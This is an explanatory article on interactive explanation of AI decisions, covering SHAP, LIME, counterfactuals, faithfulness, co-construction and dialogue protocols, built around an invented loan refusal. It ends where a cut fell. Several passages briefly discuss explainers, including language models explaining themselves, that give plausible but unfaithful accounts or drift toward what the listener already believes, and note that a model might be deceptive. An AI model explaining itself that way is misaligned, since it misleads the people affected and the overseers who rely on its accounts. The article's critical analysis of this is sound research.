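# Interactive explanation of AI systems: how people and machines build, correct and contest explanations together

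## What does it take to explain an AI system's decision?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on making AI systems' outputs understandable to people. Most current systems learn from data, and what they learn can amount to millions of interlocking numbers that even the engineers who trained the systems cannot read as a list of reasons. Banks, employers and hospitals still use such systems to make decisions about people or to advise those who do. Explanations of these decisions are usually one-way and given only once. After the system produces an output, a separate procedure generates an explanation, and a person reads it. In interactive explanation, the person can also ask further questions, point out mistakes and challenge the decision. The explanation changes as a result, and sometimes the system or the decision does too.

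The *explainer* is the person or system that explains, the *explainee* is the party that receives the explanation, and the *explanandum* is whatever needs explaining. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and defines an explanation as information that helps a particular recipient understand the explanandum, in a given context and for a given goal. By this definition, nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who it is for. The definition in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise begins "Given an audience".

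### An invented loan case

The following case is invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. A bank scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 55 + 10 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) − 0.8 × debt-to-income ratio (in per cent) − 20 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Ana earns €2,400 a month, spends 30% of it repaying debts (her debt-to-income ratio) and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 55 + 24 − 24 − 20 = 35, so the bank refuses her. The average applicant earns €2,900 a month, has a ratio of 25% and 0.2 missed payments, and scores 60.

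Ana is the explainee and the refusal is the explanandum. The explainer might be the software that writes the refusal letter or the loan officer who hands it over. Real credit models are often far more complicated than this one. A formula with three inputs hardly needs a separate explanation, since anyone can read it, but this also lets readers check each kind of explanation against what the formula does.

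### Feature attribution: SHAP and LIME

A *feature attribution* assigns each input (a "feature") a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides up the output using a rule from game theory. SHAP starts from the average prediction, here 60, and adds the bank's information about Ana one item at a time. Her income lowers the score to 55, her debt ratio to 51 and her missed payment to 35. The order doesn't affect each item's share in this formula, but it does in models where inputs interact, so SHAP then averages over all possible orders.

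For a formula that only adds up weighted inputs, and on the assumption that the inputs are independent of one another, each share is the weight times the distance from the average:

| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (€ thousands) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 10 | −5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (%) | 30 | 25 | −0.8 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −20 | −16 |
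| Total | | | | −25 |

The shares sum to −25, the gap between the average score and Ana's. Lundberg and Lee require this match. They showed that only one way of dividing the output meets this requirement and two others: an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never shrinks when its contribution grows.

Such numbers are easy to misread. The missed payment has a share of −16 because Ana is compared with an average of 0.2 missed payments, but deleting it would add 20 points because she would then have none. The shares also depend on whom Ana is compared with. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) raises this problem for salaries in loan decisions. A model cannot score an applicant with no salary, so the method has to substitute another salary, and it is unclear which. If the bank compared Ana only with people who also earn €2,400, her income would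 get a share of zero. Both comparisons are valid, but they would give Ana different ideas of how much her income affected her score.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which produces an attribution in a different way. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real case. The fit balances how closely the simple model matches the original near that case against how complicated the simple model is. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism, a problem that the accuracy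 figure had not revealed. However, a LIME explanation holds only near the case it was fitted to, so what matters for one applicant or post may not matter for the next.

### Counterfactual explanation

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ana is 15 points short, which gives her two counterfactuals:

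- With a monthly income of €3,900 and everything else the same, the bank would have approved the loan.
- With a debt-to-income ratio of 11.25% and everything else the same, the bank would have approved the loan.

To produce statements like these for a complicated model, a program searches for the input closest to the real one that gives the required output. This does not require the bank to disclose its formula or Ana to understand it. But somebody has to decide what "close" means. Whether an extra €1,500 a month is a smaller change than taking 18.75 percentage points off a debt ratio depends on the person, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single nearest one.

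Keeping "everything else the same" is also a problem because changing one feature can change another. Ana repays €720 a month. If she earned more and kept the same debts, her ratio would fall too, and she would reach 50 points at an income of about €3,265, well below €3,900. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals often leave out such links and so can require unrealistic changes from people.

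The attribution explains why Ana scored below the average applicant, while the counterfactuals describe what would have taken her past 50. They are therefore consistent, even though income accounts for only 5 of the 25 missing points and a higher income would have been enough by itself.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's output, and *plausible* to the degree that it matches what people expect. Suppose the bank told Ana that it had refused her mainly because of her low income. She does earn less than the average applicant, so most people would believe it. But with an average income she would have scored 40, and the bank would still have refused her. With an average number of missed payments she would have scored 51. Her missed payments lowered her score more than her income did, so the bank's explanation is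 plausible but unfaithful about the main reason.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned against confusing how convincing an explanation is with how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagined a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also argued that people's opinions cannot test faithfulness, since anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Because every explanation simplifies, they wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

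Measuring that degree is harder than defining it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares several tests, two of which are easy to apply to Ana's case. *Sufficiency* tests whether the output stays the same when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept, and *comprehensiveness* tests whether it changes when those inputs are removed. If average values replace the removed inputs, Ana's missed payment does well on both tests. Keeping only the missed payment gives a score of 44, which is still a refusal, and removing it gives a score of 51, which is an approval.

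A second invented bank refuses anyone who has a missed payment *or* a debt ratio above 40%, and one applicant has both. The missed payment passes the first test because it is enough for a refusal, but it fails the second because the bank would still refuse the applicant without it. Shanklin and colleagues proved that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that anyone who chooses a test must justify the choice by the setting. The choice matters in practice for lenders in the United States, who must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal.

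A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats *utility* as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do.

Explanations now often come as fluent prose, which can easily sound plausible. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes an explanation of a loan refusal written in ordinary English by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. The main reason it gave was the 48-month repayment period, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. The paper rates this text as fully faithful because it correctly reproduces the size, sign and rank of the SHAP values. The rating does not measure how well those values represent the model.

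When a language model explains its own answer, there may be no such numbers to check the explanation against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the faithfulness of these self-explanations is questionable because the model produces them the same way it produces its answers, without access to its own internal processes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its self-explanations, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. So self-explanations carry information about a model, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

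### When the record is wrong

Ana never missed a payment. The entry on her file is a recording error, and without it she scores 55 and gets the loan.

The attribution and the two counterfactuals were all faithful. The missed payment drove the score, and a higher income would have changed the result. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves, so it can be faithful even when the record the model used is false.

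Whether Ana discovers the error depends on which explanation she gets. The attribution puts the missed payment at the top, so she would probably notice it. The two counterfactuals mention only income and debt, so she might spend years paying off loans to solve a problem she does not have. Huang and Grote describe a similar applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but nothing ensures she will receive it. Their much simpler remedy is for the bank to show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

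Even if Ana does notice, she may want to know why the bank turned her down but accepted a friend on the same salary, and a letter gives her no way to ask. Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on social-science research, note that people typically ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and expect an answer that picks out the one or two causes relevant to that contrast. The writer of a one-way explanation has to guess in advance which contrast the reader has in mind.

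If the guess is wrong, people tend to fill the gap themselves. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of decisions on credit-card limits. They generally understood what an explanation contained, but when they needed something it left out, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Extra explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct them. The researchers then built a chatbot that makes clear what the original explanation cannot support before supplying the missing information. In a study with 316 participants, this chatbot made people better at recognising inferences that the explanation did not justify. Ana could easily make this kind of mistake by assuming that a share of −16 means she would get back 16 points.

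Ana also can't use the letter to report the error. As long as the entry stays on file, the formula will give 35 every time the bank runs it. She doesn't know who has the power to change anything, and the person across the desk may not have it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed five bank workers who have to explain approvals and refusals to customers after an automated system makes the decision. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. The workers often did not know the reasons, and they had few ways to add context to a case, such as the fact that a bankruptcy followed a natural disaster. Five interviews cannot show how common this arrangement is, but at a bank that works this way, an officer could agree with Ana that the entry is wrong and still be unable to do anything about the refusal.

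Ana has no part in the process, but she could take part in three ways. *Questioning* means asking for the explanation she needs, including why the bank did not approve her, and following up when the answer misses the point. Researchers call it *co-construction* when explainer and explainee decide together what to explain, how to explain it, and how well the explainee needs to understand it. *Correcting* means supplying information that changes what the system works with, such as by fixing a false entry in a record or, for people who train models, a bad reason that the model has learned. *Contesting* means challenging the refusal as wrong before someone with the authority to review and reverse it. This differs from *recourse*, in which the refusal stands and Ana changes her own circumstances before applying again.

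## What does it mean to build an explanation together?

The idea of co-construction is older than current AI. Psychologists and linguists had long studied how people explain things to each other, and in the 1980s the builders of rule-based AI programs found that a single printed explanation helped few of their users.

### How people explain things to each other

In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) treated an explanation as whatever differs between what happened and the alternative the questioner has in mind. His example is the US decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the alternative is defeating Japan by conventional means, the explanation is the number of people who would have died in a conventional campaign. If the alternative is bombing North Korea in 1951, the explanation might be that the US had no reason in 1945 to fear nuclear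 retaliation from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was a necessary condition for the bombing, but a conventional campaign would have been part of the same war, so people don't offer the war as the explanation.

Hilton added that explanations follow the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation, so they should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. Relevance depends on what the listener already knows, and people adjust to this without instruction. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a listener who supposedly knew about George, about the fight or about neither. Participants picked causes they thought the listener didn't know, so their explanations varied with the listener.

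The listener also contributes. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the knowledge and assumptions that two people share *common ground*, and the process of adding to it *grounding*. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. He had not succeeded in asking his question until she understood it. People continue in this way until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes.

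Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what happens when the speaker gets no response. Pairs of students assembled ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. One student, the director, had the finished model and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. In 14 pairs, a barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director, but the two could talk freely. In ten other pairs, the director recorded instructions on tape, and the builder followed them later, rewinding as needed. The pairs who talked got 5% of their models wrong, compared with 39% for the pairs who used tapes. One tape led to errors in all ten models. When the researchers gave it to a second builder, he got nine wrong, which suggests that the errors came from the instructions.

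This is good evidence that explainers need a response, but it doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring (the explainer's checks on what the other person has understood), because the builders with tapes also couldn't ask questions. The directors were speaking without preparation too, and Clark and Krych point out that professional writers seem to make themselves understood without immediate feedback. A bank that drafts its refusal letters carefully may therefore do much better than the tapes did. In another 14 pairs, the director could see the blocks, which cut the average building time from 194 to 90 seconds but barely changed the number of errors. In this task, at least, talking was enough to prevent most mistakes, which is encouraging for explanations by text or telephone.

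### Expert systems

Expert systems were programs that reasoned with rules supplied by specialists. Users of MYCIN, an early medical system, could ask "Why?" when it requested information and "How?" when it reached a conclusion, and it replied by displaying the deductions it was working through. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reviewed the shortcomings of such replies. They were long and repetitive, they followed the structure of the program's knowledge, and they gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. They helped engineers find faults in the rules but had limited value for most other users.

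Some researchers hoped to solve this by giving the program a model of its user. Gilbert doubted this would work, because a typical session reveals too little about users to sort them into more than a few crude types, such as "naive" and "expert". He preferred to let both sides ask questions, so the program could try out an explanation and improve it. He described the result as "jointly negotiated", more than thirty years before the current interest in co-construction.

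For this, a program has to keep track of what it has already told the user. Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, built a system that records how it put each explanation together and uses the record to deal with follow-up questions. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of the research programme, gives a sample dialogue with a program that suggests improvements to computer code:

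- The program recommends replacing the command setq with setf. The user asks "Why?", and it replies that the change makes the code easier to maintain.
- The user asks "Why?" again. MYCIN would have taken this as a question about its larger goal. The newer program takes it as a question about the statement it has just made, as most people would, and explains that setf works with more kinds of variable.
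- The user asks what one of these kinds is, gets a definition and types "Huh?". The program then gives examples.

The program takes its reasons from a stored record of how it derived the recommendation from general principles. The user's questions determine which part of the record the program presents and in what form, but they don't change the record.

Interest in explanation faded after this period and returned with machine learning. By then, according to Miller, most researchers were relying on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. His survey drew on more than 250 publications to present findings they had overlooked. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect only one or two causes, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also fit their explanations to what they think the other person believes.

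### The co-construction framework

In 2021, a group of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists proposed a framework for XAI with co-construction at its centre. They agreed with Miller that explanation is social, but thought that his phrase "transfer of knowledge" covered only part of it. They found three limitations in existing research:

- **A passive explainee.** Researchers often assume that an accurate and complete description of a system will produce understanding by itself, whoever reads it.
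- **A narrow view of the social process.** When researchers do adapt explanations to people, they mostly rely on characteristics such as expertise or personality. They pay little attention to how a person's understanding changes during the exchange.
- **A knowledge gap fixed in advance.** Researchers assume that what the explainee needs to know is settled before the conversation starts. In everyday life, people often discover what they want to know along the way, and one answer raises the next question.

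In the group's example, an algorithm recommends a very unusual combination of further training to a job seeker. Nobody can tell until she reacts whether she wants a justification, so that she can challenge the advice, or help with the next steps.

The framework has two levels. The *micro level* is the conversation itself, turn by turn. The *macro level* is the social setting participants bring to it, including their roles, their status and the usual order of an explanation, from agreeing on a topic to closing it. An applicant at a bank expects the loan officer to know the reasons for a refusal. The bank workers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had this role but often didn't know the reasons, and skill at the micro level could not have made up for that.

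The micro level depends on two activities, *monitoring* and *scaffolding*. In monitoring, each party checks what the other has understood. In scaffolding, one party adjusts its help to what the other can currently follow and withdraws it as the other progresses. The term "scaffolding" comes from studies of adults who help children with tasks slightly beyond the children's abilities. In the framework, scaffolding works in both directions. For example, a loan applicant helps the explainer by mentioning that she already understands debt ratios.

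Personalisation alone isn't co-construction. A bank might make a letter clearer by tailoring it to an applicant's age, education and financial experience, but it would still have made every choice before she responded. In co-construction, a profile like this is at most a first guess, which the explainer tests and revises.

### The formalisation, and two turns with Ana

The group expressed the micro level in symbols. Without some of their subscripts, these are:

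| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C[t] | What the explainee understands at time t |
| M(C[t]) | The explainer's estimate of C[t], inferred from questions, answers and other signals |
| G[t] | What the explainer wants the explainee to understand at time t |
| Δ(G[t], M(C[t])) | The difference between the goal and the estimate |

The explainer can't observe C[t] directly and has to work with the estimate. Monitoring updates M, and the explainer uses scaffolding to try to reduce Δ. The goal has a time index because it can change during the conversation.

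Suppose Ana's file wrongly shows a missed payment, and the explainer, whether a person or a program, can see both the formula and her file.

At t = 1, the goal G[1] is for Ana to understand what made the difference between refusal and approval. She asks why the bank refused her when a friend on the same salary got a loan. The explainer infers that she thinks salary decides the outcome and doesn't know about the missed payment. This is M(C[1]), so Δ is the role of the missed payment. The explainer can't reveal the friend's finances, but it can tell Ana that someone with her salary and debts but no missed payments would have scored 55 and got the loan. It leaves out the average applicant and the SHAP shares because she doesn't need them to follow this answer.

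At t = 2, Ana replies that she has never missed a payment. The explainer now estimates that she has understood what lowered her score, so the original gap has closed. But her reply reveals another gap, because she doesn't know where the entry came from or who can correct it. The new goal, G[2], is for her to know both, so the explainer's next move is to give her the date and source of the entry and tell her where to dispute it. The explanandum has shifted from the refusal to the entry, a change the explainer could not have planned at the start.

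The symbols describe what an explainer must track, but they aren't a working method. The group left open how to infer M from a person's signals, how to calculate Δ, and how to choose a move that reduces it. The formalisation also omits the macro level. Much of the supporting evidence comes from tasks other than explanation, such as the Lego experiment.

Another difficulty is that the explainer acts on the difference between G and M, while what matters to Ana is the difference between G and C. If the explainer overestimates her understanding, Δ reaches zero too early and the explanation stops. *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) found that speakers who tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence consistently overestimated how often listeners understood them. Explainees can make this worse by pretending to follow, because they feel some pressure to show that they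 have understood. This pressure may be weaker with machines. The 2021 group cites a study in which students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher.

### When the model explains itself

In the loan case, the explainer and the scoring formula are separate, but a large language model can help explain itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability. It defines *agentic interpretability* as a conversation over many turns in which a model actively helps a person understand it, using what it learns about what the person knows and finds confusing. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts.

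Kim and colleagues' proposal closely resembles the 2021 framework. The model's picture of the user corresponds to M, and the advice to offer unrequested clarifications and pitch explanations just beyond the user's current ability is scaffolding. But the framework can be used to explain anything, such as a refusal or a training recommendation, while Kim and colleagues mainly want people to understand the model itself, including concepts that no human has yet. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program teaches a player a superhuman idea through conversation and specially designed puzzles.

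They also suggest a test that doesn't depend on whether users feel they have understood. After the conversation, the user sees new cases and predicts a property c = f(x, y) of each input x and output y, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good. Researchers then compare the predictions with the model's actual ratings. Someone who has learned from the conversation that the model rates flowery language highly should predict its ratings better than before. This measures something close to C, whereas the framework offers only M. It isn't a complete test of understanding, since a person can predict a model's behaviour correctly but be wrong about the reasons for it.

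Kim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. Conversation can miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work and for models that might be deceptive. Even a cooperative model often can't correctly explain why it behaves as it does. The method is also hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of it, so two users will have different conversations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that a user's interpretation depends on the path the conversation took, which makes results hard to reproduce.

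Kim and colleagues propose a method that could make researchers less dependent on the model's own account. In "open-model surgery", researchers would change parts of the model's internals while asking it to explain what has changed. A false explanation would then have to fit both the evidence from the intervention and all the model's earlier answers. The paper reports no experiment testing this idea.

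### Can a negotiated explanation stay true?

An explainer and explainee who settle an explanation between them may settle on something false, and the theories above don't rule this out. Clark and Brennan's standard for successful communication is that both people believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant, and two people can meet it while sharing a mistake. The 2021 formalisation has no symbol for what the AI system actually did. The explainer has its own understanding of the explanandum and a goal for the explainee, and if either is wrong, Δ can fall to zero while Ana believes something false. Because the goal can change, an explainer who wants to end an awkward conversation could also move the goal closer to whatever Ana already believes.

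Miller's survey shows why that would be tempting. People prefer explanations that are simple, cover many events and fit their existing beliefs, and in some experiments they chose a simpler explanation over a more probable one. Miller treats truth as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. But he counts this condition as met if a fact is true *or* the explainee considers it likely, which would let a plausible falsehood through. He also suggests that a system designed to win trust should give simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs at least as much weight as likelihood. A bank that followed this advice might give Ana the plausible but unfaithful answer that her income was too low.

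Negotiation doesn't have to work this way, because people mostly negotiate which causes to mention, rather than whether the explanation is true. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of a faulty seal, and also because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. People cite the seal because everyone already takes the oxygen for granted. Citing the oxygen instead would change the explanation, but both would still be causes. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, by Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, makes the same distinction. It combines a theory of conversation with the idea that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The conversation determines which of these questions matters, but not the answer.

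In Ana's case, four things are open to negotiation, and facts about the decision limit each of them:

| What Ana and the bank can settle | What they cannot change by agreeing |
|---|---|
| **Topic:** the refusal, or the entry on her file | The file showed one missed payment when the bank calculated her score |
| **Contrast:** an otherwise identical applicant with no missed payments, or the average applicant | The missed payment accounts for 20 points in the first comparison and 16 in the second |
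| **Vocabulary:** "a debt-to-income ratio of 30%", or "€720 of your €2,400 a month" | Both phrases have to describe the same debt |
| **Depth:** the main reason, or the whole formula | The main reason is the missed payment, so a short answer can't name her income instead |

Ana's objection fits this division. Her correction is a reason for the bank to change the file and reconsider the loan, but not for the explainer to change its account of how the score arose.

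Depth is the hardest of the four to keep separate from the facts, because leaving something out can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true. The two counterfactuals about Ana's income and debts are an example.

The division also requires something to check the explanation against. The expert system had its stored record, and Ana's bank has a formula that anyone can run again. For a complicated model, the explainer may have only an approximation, such as a LIME explanation. A language model explaining itself may have no record of its reasons, and then neither party can tell which parts of its account are fixed. Kim and colleagues recommend that the model write a summary after the conversation, so that people have a document to share and criticise. This would help them notice misunderstandings, but even a clear summary would repeat any mistakes in the conversation. The summary is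 much more useful if somebody compares it with the model's behaviour in new cases.

In 1989, Gilbert left open the related question of how one party comes to give way when two hold opposite beliefs. He thought that researchers understood little about this. Running the formula again settles a disagreement about how the bank calculated the score. But if the disagreement is about whether Ana paid a bill on time, somebody has to look at the payment records, because neither the formula nor further conversation can settle it.

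## What moves make up an explanation dialogue?

To reply sensibly to Ana, a program has to recognise what she is doing. "I never missed a payment" and "What if I had never missed a payment?" use almost the same words, but the first disputes a fact and the second asks about a hypothetical case. Researchers have therefore used transcripts of conversations to catalogue the *moves* people make, such as asking, explaining, acknowledging and objecting.

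### A protocol from 398 conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built their catalogue from 398 explanation dialogues in 20 transcripts. Of these dialogues, 145 came from the US Supreme Court, 118 from journalists' interviews, 50 from question-and-answer sessions on the website Reddit, and 85 from conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers labelled each passage by hand as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument. They then worked out which moves can follow which, and wrote the result as the rules of a game between a questioner and an explainer:

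- The questioner asks something, or the explainer offers an explanation unasked. Sometimes an argument opens the dialogue instead.
- After a question, the explainer either explains or asks what the questioner means.
- After an explanation, the questioner can acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or challenge it. A follow-up leads to a further explanation on the same topic, and this can happen many times. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.
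- A challenge opens an argument inside the explanation. The other party can accept the challenge, answer it with a counterargument or explain further. When the argument ends, the two can go back to the explanation.

By these rules, an objection is a normal part of explaining and doesn't mean that the explanation has failed.

The dialogues, except those on Reddit, were most likely to end with an explanation, so the last answer often got no acknowledgement. An older model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes an examination stage to test whether the explanation has succeeded, but Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts. Their protocol relies on the questioner's acknowledgement, which people sometimes give without having understood.

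To test the protocol, the researchers had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and the player could discuss these predictions with the agent in a chat window. A hidden person wrote the agent's messages according to the protocol. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, moves overlapped, for example when a player asked a follow-up question and began an argument before getting an answer.

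The 95% fit is less impressive than it sounds because the hidden person was following the rules, so only the players could break them. The test also didn't measure whether players understood the predictions any better. In one dialogue, the agent predicted that the opponent would build towards Houston. The player replied that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed because the opponent was now looking there. The protocol would also have allowed a counterargument. It lists the possible replies to an objection, but the agent needed evidence from outside the conversation to choose the right one.

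An earlier report on the same transcripts, *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), noted that people hardly ever argued with the chatbots. But the chatbots were very weak. One was Eliza, from the 1960s, and others kept asking unrelated questions to hide their limitations. We can therefore learn little from this finding about how people argue with current AI.

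### Who makes which moves

In *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) studied 65 dialogues from a *Wired* video series in which experts explain 13 topics, such as black holes and blockchain, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert. Five annotators labelled all 1,550 turns.

One label, the *dialogue act*, describes the form of a turn. The ten acts include various kinds of question and answer, as well as agreeing, disagreeing and informing statements. Another label, the *explanation move*, describes what the turn contributes to the explanation. The annotators needed both because a single form can do several jobs. A check question, for instance, can test what listeners already know, test whether they have understood, or ask for an explanation. The ten moves divided up as follows:

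| Explanation move | Explainer's turns (%) | Explainee's turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an explanation | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| Test prior knowledge | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| Give feedback, such as correcting an error | 7.7 | 29.5 |
| Test understanding | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Request an explanation | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Signal understanding | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| Provide extra information | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Assess the listener by rephrasing or hinting | 1.3 | 0.1 |
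| Signal non-understanding | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Other | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Besides asking questions, explainees gave explanations of their own in over a third of their turns, which shows the explainer what they already believe. They signalled understanding 104 times and non-understanding only 16 times. Perhaps they usually did understand, but explainers still checked, using about one turn in five to test what the listener knew or had understood. A program that only waits for users to report confusion would leave out much of this monitoring.

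The mix of moves also changed with the listener. Informing statements made up 34% of turns with children and 53% with fellow experts, while check questions were rarer with experts.

The annotators agreed only moderately on the moves, with a score of 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody in these edited videos had a loan at stake, and explainees disagreed in only 10 of their 760 turns, so the Supreme Court transcripts are probably a better guide to disputes. Counts of moves also don't measure whether a conversation worked, so *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) applies the same labels to everyday explanations and adds a quality rating for each dialogue.

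### Kinds of question

"What" questions were the most common in Madumal and colleagues' transcripts, but that label covered everything except "why" and "how". For AI systems, a more useful list comes from interviews with designers of AI products, which produced 31 typical questions. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, used this list to check their own system, which could represent 30 of them. Some concern the data, the system's accuracy or its overall logic. Others concern a single prediction, and these need different calculations:

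| Ana's question | What the program does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me? | Calculates a feature attribution | Compared with the average applicant, she lost 16 points for the missed payment, 5 for income and 4 for debt |
| Why didn't it approve me? | Searches for a counterfactual | With no missed payments, she would have scored 55 |
| What if my debt ratio were 20%? | Changes the input and runs the formula again | She would score 43, which is still a refusal |
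| How does my debt ratio matter? | Varies that input alone | Each percentage point lowers the score by 0.8 |

Slack and colleagues left out social questions, such as what results other people have had with a system. Ana's most important question, who put the entry on her file, isn't about the model either, and none of these calculations would answer it.

When people answer such questions, they often support a claim with one premise and omit another, as Berman (2026) found in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, a study of explanations by medical experts and lay people. "Your score is low because your file shows a missed payment" leaves Ana to infer that missed payments lower scores. Berman developed a way to generate these shortened explanations from a family of models that includes weighted sums like the bank's formula. The method ensures that the inferences the explanations invite match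 the model's reasoning. A workshop with orthopaedic surgeons indicated that they could interpret the results correctly.

### Interaction without conversation

Explanations can also be interactive without conversation. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, reviewed 48 studies and divided interactive techniques into three groups. *Selective* techniques let people choose which part of an explanation to look at, such as the part about debt. *Mutable* techniques let them change an input, such as an applicant's income, and see the effect. *Dialogic* techniques involve an exchange of questions and answers.

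A mutable explanation can sometimes replace a conversation. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that lets users add and withdraw constraints on an explanation, and reuse part of one answer in the next query. With a similar tool, Ana might hold her income and the missed payment constant, and learn that she needs a debt ratio of 11.25%. If she added that she can't get below 15%, the tool would find no solution, because at 15% she would score only 47. She would have to withdraw a constraint. If she let the number of missed payments vary, she would see that the bank would have approved her with none, which would lead her to the false entry.

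*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives a hypothetical example that mixes these techniques, in which a program distinguishes photos of dogs from photos of fish. An explanation suggests that the program is relying on the background of a fish photo. The user asks for the training images that most influenced the result, then resubmits the photo with the background removed. This last move tests the explanation against the program's behaviour, so the user doesn't have to accept it on trust.

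### What people can send back

Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, classify what people can give an AI system. The examples here are invented, and involve a bank analyst who is helping to train a credit model:

| Input | Example |
|---|---|
| Examples and labels | The analyst marks past loans as repaid or unpaid |
| Ratings | She gives a prediction a thumbs-up |
| Implicit signals | The software records which applications she opens first |
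| Confirming or rejecting a rule | She rejects "refuse anyone with a missed payment" |
| Editing a rule | She changes the limit from one missed payment to three |
| Confirming or rejecting an explanation | She agrees with a refusal but not with the reason |
| Editing an explanation | She marks the applicant's postcode as irrelevant |
| Explaining her own judgement | She would approve a loan because the applicant has nearly paid off another |

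An edited explanation gives the model the right answer, as a label does, and also identifies a bad reason. But a rejection alone, such as a click on a thumbs-down button, doesn't show what is wrong. Dix and colleagues point out that an expert may mean that the model used the wrong reason, while a novice may mean that the explanation didn't help. The expert's complaint calls for a change to the model, and the novice's for a clearer explanation. The explanation might also be unfaithful to the model, in which case the method that produced it needs fixing.

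People's explanations also need careful interpretation, because they often apply only to the case at hand. In Dix and colleagues' example, a recruiter might choose one candidate because of their PhD and many publications, and another because of their industrial experience and large grants. A program that turned either reason into a general rule would misrepresent how the recruiter decides.

Ana's correction doesn't fit any of these categories well. She wants the bank to fix her record and has no interest in teaching the model anything.

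### How software answers a question

TalkToModel, the system that Slack and colleagues built, answers questions about models that classify cases from a table of data. It handles each question in three steps:

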